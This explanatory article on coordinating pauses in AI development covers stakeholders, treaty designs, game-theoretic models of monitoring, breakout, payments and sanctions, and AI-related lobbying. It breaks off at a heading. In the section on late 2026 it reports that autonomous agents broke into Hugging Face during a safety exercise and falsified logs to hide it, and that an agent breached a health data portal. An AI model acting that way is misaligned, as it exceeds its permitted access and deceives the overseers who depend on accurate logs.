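# Lobbying, inducements and coercion in coordinating pauses on AI development

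## What a coordinated pause is and who would have to agree

A coordinated pause on AI development is an agreement by two or more AI developers or states to stop advancing AI capability past a stated point, either for a set time or until some condition is met. No such agreement exists. The stated point may be a level of capability or a ceiling on compute, the computing capacity (mainly specialised AI chips in data centres) that developers use to train and run models. Compute is easier to measure than capability, so most detailed proposals start with a compute ceiling.

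Many of the people who want a pause fear that developers may build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task, before anyone knows how to keep it under control. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, base their case on an estimate, which they attribute to many experts, of around a 10% chance that future AI advances cause human extinction. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of this danger. They add that a halt would help against mass unemployment, misuse and instability between states, so a government could want one without accepting the argument about extinction. How much each party would sacrifice for a pause depends on how large it thinks the risk is, and people disagree widely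 about that.

A single company or country can pause alone without anyone else's consent, but its rivals can carry on. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China stopped together but enforced nothing on anyone else, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. These are rough figures from late 2025, and they measure the time to reach today's frontier, not superintelligence. They are still the main reason advocates want other parties bound as well.

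Pacing means deliberately slowing capability development without stopping it. A developer that trains its next model a year later than it could have is pacing. If the developer and its rivals agree not to train such a model until outside inspectors approve, that is a coordinated pause.

A permanent ban has no end date and no condition for lifting it, but campaigners do not always use "pause" and "ban" this way. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a "prohibition" on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely, and strong public support. That is a pause by the definition above because it has a condition for lifting it, though it would be a ban in practice if the condition were never met. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes a November 2026 post in which Yassamin Ansari,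 a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, wrote that Congress should both pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

### Whose consent matters

The first group is the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. In the United States they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In a pause, they would forgo the next generation of models and the income they expect from it, and the leading company would lose the benefit of its lead. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposal would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

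The United States and China are home to most frontier development, and every serious design for a pause includes both. The United States would have to give up its technological lead, which Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks of their plan, and China would have to give up the prospect of closing the gap. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, said at a panel reported by the US broadcaster VOA that agreement is difficult because America is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Each country would also have to let the other check on its data centres, with some risk that secrets leak.

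The governments in the chip supply chain would also have to agree. Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced AI chips, the Netherlands has the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and South Korean firms produce much of the specialised memory. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive chips, and few places can make them, so a coalition that could count chips at the factory would know roughly who could train which models. A pause could reduce these countries' sales and subject their factories' output to outside tracking. The MIRI design allows for states with this kind of leverage to join its governing council.

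Most other states have no frontier developer and would give up only the option of having one later. Their consent still matters, because compute in one country can serve a developer in another. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The department did not adopt the rule to bring about a pause, but inspectors of a pause would also have to account for chips rented in third countries.

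### Lobbying, inducement and coercion

Some of these parties would agree to a pause because they fear what happens without one. The rest need another reason, and the ways to give them one are broadly lobbying, inducements and coercion.

Lobbying is any attempt to influence public officials. It includes private meetings, election spending and public campaigns, such as the 2025 statement on superintelligence.

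An inducement is a benefit offered on condition that a party joins or complies. For example, a coalition might let a state with few chips use shared AI data centres for permitted purposes if it signs. Economists call an inducement a side payment when it transfers money, technology or another good from those who gain by an agreement to those who would lose.

Coercion is threatening or imposing harm to make a party join a pause or comply with it, as when a coalition puts economic sanctions on a state that refuses to halt a large training run.

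Inducement and coercion both depend on a condition. American limits on chip sales to China hurt Chinese developers, but VOA describes their purpose as keeping the US technological advantage, and a Chinese promise to stop training would not lift them. Washington would be offering an inducement if it offered to relax the limits in return for a halt, and using coercion if it threatened to tighten them until Beijing agreed to halt.

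Lobbying, inducements and coercion can each affect both whether a state joins an agreement (participation) and whether it keeps to the agreement after joining (compliance). A pause can fail on participation because an important state stays outside as a non-party. It can also fail with every state inside, if one of them resumes forbidden work to gain a lead, secretly or openly. This is usually called breakout. Verification is how parties check that others are complying.

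Full participation in a pause does not guarantee compliance, as an exchange in the forum discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement of its own plan shows. One commenter wanted American and Chinese officials stationed permanently in each other's AI laboratories, with new findings kept from everyone else. Another replied that both governments would then learn of any very efficient method for building superintelligence, and that each could use it without the other knowing. Both governments would be participating fully, but compliance would depend on each being too afraid of the technology to run it even unobserved.

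### Two full designs

Most calls for a pause are no longer than a page. Two groups have worked out in some detail what the parties would stop doing, and their proposals differ.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI published their draft agreement in November 2025. It would limit training by the total number of arithmetic operations, known as FLOP, that go into a model. Training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be prohibited, runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, so developers could not lawfully repeat either run, though people could keep using existing models. They chose a cautious limit because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and because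 they think setting it too high would do far more damage than setting it too low.

No one could keep more than 16 top-grade chips, measured in Nvidia H100s, together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half its peak speed, an H100 performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second. At that rate, an unmonitored cluster of the permitted size could reach the level of computation that requires approval in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the prohibited level.

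AI capabilities can advance even under a cap on compute, because better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations. The draft by Scher and colleagues therefore also restricts research that advances towards superintelligence, along with research that would undermine verification. The restrictions would last until developers could proceed safely, which they say might take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first executive council, and as many other countries as possible would then join. Scher and colleagues believed the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at the time of writing, but they warned that progress in AI could weaken it and saw no political will for it yet.

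*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, is a scenario, not a treaty text. The group's earlier *AI 2027* was a forecast, but this scenario recommends a course of events that the group considers plausible enough to aim for. The essential members are the US and Chinese governments, whose decisive action in the scenario delays superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

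Plan A also differs in what it restricts. Commenters on the AI Futures Project announcement describe a scenario in which compute keeps growing while the parties deliberately suppress improvements in algorithms, so AI keeps getting better, mostly because there is more hardware. Plan A is therefore a pause on superintelligence and a form of pacing for less capable AI, whereas the MIRI ceiling is below the level of models that already exist. One commenter preferred the reverse of Plan A, restricting the supply of chips while letting algorithms advance, and guessed that this alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

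Nobody has settled whether a small group could discover a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware. If one could, limits on giant data centres would not prevent it, and a pause would also have to restrict research and publication. One critic of Plan A thinks such a discovery is probable and wants criminal penalties for spreading advanced AI knowledge. Another participant answered that around 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If so, controlling chips would slow that progress too. The MIRI team would restrict both chips and research, and accepts that this intrudes more on science.

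The two groups also seem to expect different endings. According to one reader in the same discussion, Plan A assumes the treaty will eventually collapse, and slowing AI development is worthwhile to the extent that it lets research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) get ahead of capability. The scenario comes with a longer alternative, Plan S, which aims to gain more than 25 years. One of the scenario's writers called Plan S a serious proposal that might be better than Plan A.

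### Where matters stood in late 2026

In July 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were built on OpenAI models and carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. They broke in during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, according to VOA, citing Reuters. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

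Beyond the case for better containment at one company, these events raised a problem for governments. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if such agents got into sensitive Chinese or American systems, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes him in support of a hotline.

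People in the AI industry were discussing a slowdown. Employees of AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", and in September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that the industry pace its progress. President Trump rejected the proposal.

In the same month, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led a first round of talks on AI, shortly before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. At the summit, the two countries established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title does not imply that the talks are about superintelligence in the sense used above. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and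 China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

The channel needs many rules and procedures before it can work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff to the job. Similarly, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed a shared definition of "major risk" as the first item for November.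 It also called for reporting deadlines and some consequence for failing to report. A pause would also need shared definitions and reporting duties, so this work could be useful for one later, though neither government has described it as preparation for a pause.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA did not find this in any written statement from the meeting. Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not say what they would be or when they would apply. According to the official account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination so that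 AI always remains under human control.

The next round of the dialogue itself was a separate event. Both governments had confirmed it for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. It is unconfirmed whether the delegations met that day and, if so, what they agreed. Beforehand, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

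None of this is a pause agreement. Neither government has agreed to stop or slow any training run, and they have set no limit on capability or compute for inspectors to check. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports a post in which Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, insisted that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The American companies' voluntary accord with the White House is not a pause either. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists its first deadlines, which include an internal team and an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026 and minimum standards for internal controls a month later. A company could meet all of these deadlines without slowing the training of its next model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution,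 a Washington research institute, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI between the US and China was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

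## When a pause needs payments or penalties to hold

Whether a pause needs payments or penalties depends on what each government would do if it were sure the other was pausing. If both would pause too, they only have to reassure each other. If either would use the chance to get ahead, reassurance is not enough, and the agreement has to change what each side gets by cheating.

In what game theorists call a trust dilemma, each side likes mutual restraint best, but would rather race than be the only one holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, even though both prefer mutual restraint to a race.

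### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They start from two premises held by people who want the United States to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. A rival that saw the advantage coming would then have reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. A system able to defeat any army would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge would have more power than any court or legislature could check. A state that believed all this would want superintelligence only if it thought a rival was about to build it.

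On this view, a pause mainly needs verification to hold. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) show how changing the payoffs can turn one game into the other. They begin with payoffs that they attribute to supporters of racing. Then they lower the value of a mutual race because it is dangerous, lower the value of racing alone because a small lead may not bring domination, and raise the value of mutual restraint because cooperation has benefits of its own.

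| What a country gets | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

With the trust dilemma payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks its rival has more than a one in three chance of doing the same, but with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, it should race even if it is certain that its rival will hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers only as a ranking, so the exact threshold of one in three isn't meaningful. It does illustrate Katzke and Futerman's point that the worse a race is compared with mutual restraint, the less confidence each side needs in the other, so verification can be far from perfect. They think enforcement would hardly be necessary.

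Their argument still depends on governments seeing the danger as they do. In one of their own examples, the United States expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers both outcomes equally terrible, so it builds. For verification to change that decision, it would have to reduce the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%.

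*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how much a state must fear losing control of AI before it would hold back. In the model, a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe for everyone. Suppose two states are level, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to win. By the paper's formulas, both states race if they judge a catastrophe less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, they are in a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back only if the other did. Above that, each would hold back even if the other raced.

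Unequal states have different thresholds for pausing. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both race or both pause, it pauses once a catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as a safe win is good, whatever the follower does. The follower pauses only when that ratio is above about 3.6. Between these thresholds, the leader pauses and the follower races, and the leader cannot get the follower to pause by proving that its own pause is real.

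These thresholds are rough. The 15% comes from surveys of AI researchers, and the paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 statement on superintelligence.

Nobody can observe a government's payoffs directly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that China is not obviously speaking or acting in public as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence, but warns that it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. That sounds more like a trust dilemma than a prisoner's dilemma. It still makes sense to plan for a prisoner's dilemma, because a pause built for one should also work in a trust dilemma, though at greater expense, while a pause that relies on reassurance would fail if either side turned out to be in a prisoner's dilemma.

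### Deterring a secret breakout

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Texas A&M economist Gan models the harder case as a game in which a leader and a follower each either pause or secretly advance. Each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control of the outcome at another 4. If both make the same choice, each expects half of that control. A catastrophe destroys everything of value, and its probability is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

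| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate (C): both countries pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Breakout (T): it advances and the other does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Race (R): both countries advance | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Wait (S): it pauses while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

A country does better by advancing whether the other pauses (3.2 instead of 2.5) or advances (1.0 instead of 0.6). Without monitoring, both advance and each gets 1.0, though each would get 2.5 if both paused.

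Gan then adds monitoring, which both countries pay for. If inspectors find a secret programme within the response window, the other country restarts its own and the two race again. For a follower's breakout, this window is the time the follower needs to catch up with the paused leader, minus any time the leader needs to restart.

A country that complies gets *C* = 2.5. A country that cheats gets *T* = 3.2 if it escapes detection and *R* = 1.0 if it is caught. If the chance of detection is *q*, cheating is worth 3.2 × (1 − *q*) + 1.0 × *q* on average. Complying is at least as good as cheating when *q* is at least (*T* − *C*)/(*T* − *R*), which is 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

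The longer the window, the lower the monitoring rate needed for a 32% chance of at least one finding. In Gan's model, the minimum rate, called the deterrence bound, is 0.383 divided by the length of the window in months, where 0.383 is the natural logarithm of (T − R)/(C − R). With a 12-month window, inspectors need at least 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average.

The participation bound is the highest monitoring rate a country will accept. Each country gains 1.5 from a pause (2.5 instead of 1.0) but loses 27 times the monitoring rate, so it will accept at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. A pause can hold as long as deterrence requires a rate no higher than this, and at the start the required rate is well below it.

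A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a country with exactly these payoffs, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A government unsure of its rival's payoffs might want to reduce that chance of success to 10%, which would require 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either country would pay for.

Even with enough monitoring, a mutual race remains a stable outcome in Gan's game, because neither country wants to pause alone. Monitoring in effect turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, in which each government still has to believe that the other will pause but now has a reason to believe it.

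### Why growing compute ends the agreement

Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months during a pause. The response window therefore shrinks, because a country that starts a secret programme later has more hardware for it. At the start of the pause, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a halted leader, because much of its progress comes from learning what the leader has already done, and there is less to learn as it gets closer. After a year of compliance it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, although the gap in capability has not changed.

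A shorter window needs more monitoring. The deterrence and participation bounds meet when the window is 6.89 months long, and the follower's window shrinks to that length in month 18.9. By month 24, enough monitoring could still deter a breakout, but neither country would agree to it because it would leave each with a payoff of 0.70, less than the 1.0 it could get by racing.

The date is sensitive to almost everything.

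| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader expects 60% of control after a race | 2.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |
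| Both do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |

Restarting AI development could be slow if the limits are built into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that one side might secretly learn to bypass such limits, and that the other might then need longer to disable the limits on its own chips. This would give the cheating side more time to build a lead.

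Month 18.9 is an illustration, not a forecast, because Gan says that no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and control, and he chose the monitoring cost of 27 for illustration. He assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that a country cannot abandon a secret programme once it has begun. His monitoring cost covers resources but not the military or commercial secrets that inspectors might learn. When he replaces his chosen risks with those in his simulation, where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, cooperation can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

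Two other assumptions matter even more. First, Gan treats a country as having lost its position once its rival overtakes it, even briefly. In his simulation, a follower that cheated throughout a 36-month pause would overtake the paused leader, but after restarting, the leader would still be first to build AI better than the top human experts. A follower's breakout is therefore worth so much only if a temporary lead is useful in itself. Second, the pause gets harder to sustain over time only because he assumes compute grows. An agreement that froze the number of chips as well as their use would prevent this. Plan A, which includes a five-year pause, has no such freeze, so its parties would probably need much cheaper monitoring or some way of making cheating less attractive.

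### A follower that would rather race

Gan assumes that both countries agree on the risks. A real follower might think the danger is smaller than the leader does and dislike a pause that kept it in second place. The following illustration, which is not in Gan's paper, keeps his values for survival, control and costs but changes the risks and the shares of control. It also assumes transferable payoffs, meaning that the follower gains in full whatever the leader gives up.

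The follower expects a 2% risk of catastrophe under a pause and 10% in a race. It expects a 0.3 share of control if the pause freezes its position, and 0.6 if both countries race. The leader expects a 10% risk and a 0.7 share under a pause, and a 40% risk and a 0.4 share in a race.

| | Payoff from a pause | Payoff from a race | Gain from pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | 0.98 × (1 + 1.2) − 0.2 = 1.956 | 0.90 × (1 + 2.4) − 0.8 = 2.26 | −0.304 |
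| Leader | 0.90 × (1 + 2.8) − 0.2 = 3.22 | 0.60 × (1 + 1.6) − 0.8 = 0.76 | 2.46 |

The follower refuses. Better verification would not help, because the follower prefers a race to a pause that everyone honours. Game theorists call this order of preferences Deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game with the same structure. In a single round, two players get 2 each if both develop unsafely and 1 each if both develop safely. Over a whole race, though, unsafe players also build up a risk of losing everything, and mutual safety is better for both once that risk passes about 13%. Persuasion could change the follower's answer in a similar way. If it came to believe that a race carried a risk of about 19% rather than 10%, it would sign without being paid.

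Otherwise the leader can pay the follower to pause. The leader gains 2.46 from a pause and the follower loses 0.304, so any payment between those figures leaves both better off than a race. With a payment of 1, the follower ends up with 2.956 and the leader with 2.22. The follower has an incentive to exaggerate its reluctance, because the leader cannot see that 0.304 would be enough.

The leader could instead threaten a penalty if the follower refuses. If the follower believes the threat, and the penalty would lower its payoff by more than 0.304, it does better by signing. The follower then gets 1.956, less than the 2.26 it would have had with no deal and no threat, and the leader keeps the whole 3.22. The payment and the threat produce the same pause and the same total of 5.176, but divide that total differently, which also bears on whether the pause is legitimate. A follower that signed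 under threat would have a reason to leave as soon as the threat weakened.

The assumption that payoffs can be transferred between parties is optimistic. Money may not make up for lost strategic control, and paying the follower in advanced chips would give it more hardware for a breakout.

### From a signature to compliance

Payments and penalties can also improve compliance, but only if they depend on what the country does after signing. In Gan's original example, both countries want the pause and each is tempted to cheat. Suppose the leader pays the follower an amount *t* and withdraws it if inspectors detect a breakout. Complying is worth C + *t*, undetected cheating is worth T + *t*, and detected cheating is worth R. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating falls from (T − C)/(T − R) to (T − C)/(T − R + *t*). With *t* at 0.5, it falls from 32% to 26%.

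A fine of the same size has the same effect. Complying is then worth C, undetected cheating T, and detected cheating R − *t*, which gives the same formula. An unconditional payment, which the follower keeps whatever it does, adds *t* to all three outcomes, so the figure stays at 32%.

A fine has an advantage over a payment here because a fine that works costs nothing, so the countries can spend as much on monitoring as before. A fine of 0.5 on the follower would reduce the window they need from 6.89 months to 5.4. On Gan's figures, the pause could then last until about month 25 or 26.

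A payment of 0.5 cuts the leader's gain from 1.5 to 1.0, so the leader will spend less on monitoring unless the follower pays part of the cost. The leader might also be more tempted to cheat. If it could stop paying once inspectors caught it, the chance of detection needed to deter it would rise from 32% to 41%. The parties could avoid this by putting the money in escrow and giving it to the follower if the leader cheats.

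The reluctant follower is much harder to hold to a pause. Suppose it expects a 5% risk of catastrophe if it alone advances, and so values a successful breakout at 3.95. A payment of 0.304 is just enough to get it to sign, but it then values a pause and a race equally, so it loses nothing if inspectors catch it cheating. Only certain detection would deter it. A conditional payment of 1 lowers the required chance of detection to 74%, and a payment of 2 lowers it to 54%. Even at 2.46, the most the leader would pay, the required chance is 48%. A signing bonus that the follower kept regardless would have no effect after signing, since the follower would still prefer to race.

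Payments and fines are added in the formula, so a payment of 1 and a fine of 1 work as well as a payment of 2. The leader could get more compliance for the same money by using both.

Payments and penalties do little to deter cheating if a breakout is valuable enough. If it were worth 20 in Gan's example instead of 3.2, deterrence would need a 92% chance of detection, and a fine of 0.5 would lower the required chance only to 90%. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that no realistic commitment between states can change the relative payoffs when survival is at stake, and they conclude that states should rely on trust and verification. But if the prize for cheating is that large and a state wants it, relying on trust is not safe either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that verification only provides information while enforcement changes the payoff from cheating, and they think both become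 central if racing is more attractive than they have argued. They also note that there are few concrete proposals for enforcement.

### Credible promises and threats

All of these calculations assume that each side believes what the other says it will do. The deterrent in Gan's game is the threat to restart, so he checks whether a country would carry it out. After inspectors find a breakout, the compliant country restarts, because racing gives it a payoff of 1.0 and waiting gives it 0.6. But if it put the risk of catastrophe in a race above about 53%, and nothing else changed, it would do better to wait, and its threat would not be credible. Cooperation therefore starts late when Gan uses his simulated risks. For the first 6.1 months the leader would rather wait than race, and the threat works only after more safety research has lowered the risk of a race enough.

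The more a government fears an AI race, the more it wants a pause, but the less credible its threat to resume racing if a rival cheats. To deter cheating, such a government needs a penalty it would be willing to impose, such as a trade sanction, which would be less dangerous than restarting development.

Sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them. Once the follower has refused, the leader gains by imposing them only if they might change the follower's mind, discourage other states from refusing, or slow the follower down. In Gan's simulation, slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Halving how fast it learns from the leader lengthens the catch-up time to 14.9 months. Because measures like these slow the follower down, it can easily believe that the leader would take them.

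A threat of penalties works only if the other side believes that complying will spare it from them. A country may doubt that the leader in AI would lift its penalties in return for compliance. American limits on chip sales have this problem, because the United States would still want its technological lead during a pause and so would have a reason to keep the limits.

Payments also depend on a believable promise. A follower that gave up its programme in return for later payments would worry that the leader might stop paying, and a leader that paid everything at the start would have nothing left to withhold if the follower restarted its programme. Regular instalments reduce both risks because neither side ever gives much more than it has received.

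### Free riding among many states

No court can force a state to join a treaty or keep to it. Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), in Gan's summary, argues that environmental treaties work when their terms make participation and compliance self-enforcing, meaning that no state can gain by staying out, leaving or cheating, given how the others would respond. Gan's participation and deterrence bounds apply the same test to two countries.

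With more states, each can hope to enjoy the others' restraint without contributing, which economists call free riding. Suppose there are ten identical states, and each one that holds back loses 3.5 but gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. Each gets 6.5 if all ten hold back, but nothing if they all try to free ride.

A treaty among all ten would not last if states could leave freely. A state that left would get 9 from the others' restraint and give up nothing, so states would keep leaving until four remained, each with a net gain of 0.5. If one of those four left, the other three would each be giving up 3.5 for a benefit of 3 and would abandon the treaty too, so the fourth stays in. The six states outside the treaty get 4 each and give up nothing.

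A penalty of more than 2.5 on any non-party would keep all ten states in the pause, if the members were willing to impose it. The four members could also pay a fifth state to join. Joining would leave that state 2.5 worse off, and the members would gain 4 between them, though each would prefer the others to pay. The ozone treaty used both payments and trade penalties to encourage states to take part.

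Each state that cuts pollution helps a little, so a treaty with four members is still worth something. With AI, if superintelligence built anywhere endangers everyone, a single state outside the pause that is able to build it could undo the restraint of all the rest. But very few states could do so today, and rivals cooperate more easily when there are few of them and they share a large stake. Based on earlier theoretical work, Roussel and colleagues expect that a moratorium would become harder to sustain with more players, but their own model has only two.

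States without a frontier developer should be cheap to recruit at first, but the last ones to join could be the most expensive. Once a pause was under way, developers who wanted to continue would look for a state to host them, and a state would gain more from hosting them as fewer others were willing to.

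## Lobbying and election money for and against slowing AI

American participation in a pause would depend on the president and Congress. The president could make an executive agreement with China without a vote, but a formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. A law binding American developers would have to pass both chambers and avoid a veto, and most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to reach a final vote. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* notes that it is much easier to stop or dilute an AI law than to pass one, because supporters have to win at every stage and opponents need to win at only one.

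Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections of November 2026. UA.News' *Суперкомитет Трампа потратил $471 млн на выборы в США* gives them 260 of the 435 House seats and a gain of nine in the Senate. If they lost no Senate seats, they will have 56, counting the independents who sit with them. They would then need four Republican senators to pass most laws, and 11 Republican senators and 30 House Republicans to override a veto. President Trump has already rejected Amodei's milder proposal for pacing, so a law imposing a pause before 2029 would need either his agreement or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

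### How influence reaches officials

Donors can get meetings that other people can't. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment in which an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. The group told some randomly chosen offices that these members were campaign donors. Senior officials in those offices made themselves available three to four times as often as in the rest. A meeting doesn't prove that anyone's vote changed, but a company that can reach a senator directly can object to a bill before most people have heard of it.

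The president matters most for an agreement with China, and the largest sums went to his side. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), by the Campaign Legal Center, which wants limits on political spending, reports that the AI industry joined other donors in giving millions to Trump's incoming administration from late 2024. It argues that the industry got influence over policy in return. MAGA Inc., which supports Trump, is a super PAC, so it may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Its post-election filing of 3 December, *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), shows that it spent $471 million in 2026 up to 23 November, about four times what the two main AI networks spent together.

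Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave MAGA Inc. $2.5 million in the period covered by that filing, according to UA.News. They contributed $116 million over the whole election cycle, mainly to Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler. They also have large interests in cryptocurrency and other technology, so much of this money may have had little to do with AI.

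A super PAC can also threaten legislators with spending against them. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, as saying that the largest AI super PAC set out to "intimidate" lawmakers who might support AI safety or regulation. If such a threat works, a legislator drops a bill before the super PAC spends anything, and election filings don't record the threat.

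Public campaigns pressure the same legislators through their voters. No Democratic election advertisement mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in the 2026 cycle, according to ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), which draws on a Politico investigation. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would be much more frightened of these voters than of pro-AI spending.

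Legislators can also trade one measure for another, or attach a measure to a bill that Congress has to pass. In May 2025 the industry's allies added a clause to the federal budget bill barring states from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years. A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, so the clause did not need 60 votes. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. According to ynet, the attempt united the industry's opponents.

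### What the money was for

Hardly any AI election money was about a pause. Leading the Future, the industry super PAC that Haworth criticised, planned to spend up to $125 million on candidates who favour a single national approach to regulation, according to Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Such an approach means preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. Congress could override the AI laws that California, Colorado and New York have passed.

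Leading the Future's rival network, Public First, wants binding rules for frontier developers. It is led by two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. Its spending is not support for a pause, since a developer could follow such rules and keep training larger models, and NDTV Profit describes both networks as promoters of AI. Leading the Future would very probably oppose a pause, but in 2026 it was fighting over state laws.

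*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups involved, lists a third set of committees as "AI Populists". They object mainly to who controls AI, and they want to make the industry's money a liability for any politician who accepts it. AI-industry employees and two unions of teachers and academics fund Guardrails Alliance. Tomorrow Together's leaders include former Democratic campaign staff.

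A few candidates went as far as calling for a ban. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called in October for a ban on superintelligent AI and on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves. His Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, lost despite about $1 million in support from another pro-AI group. At least one incoming senator has therefore campaigned for more than regulation, though El-Sayed's victory does not show that his position on AI won him the seat.

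### Two networks built alike

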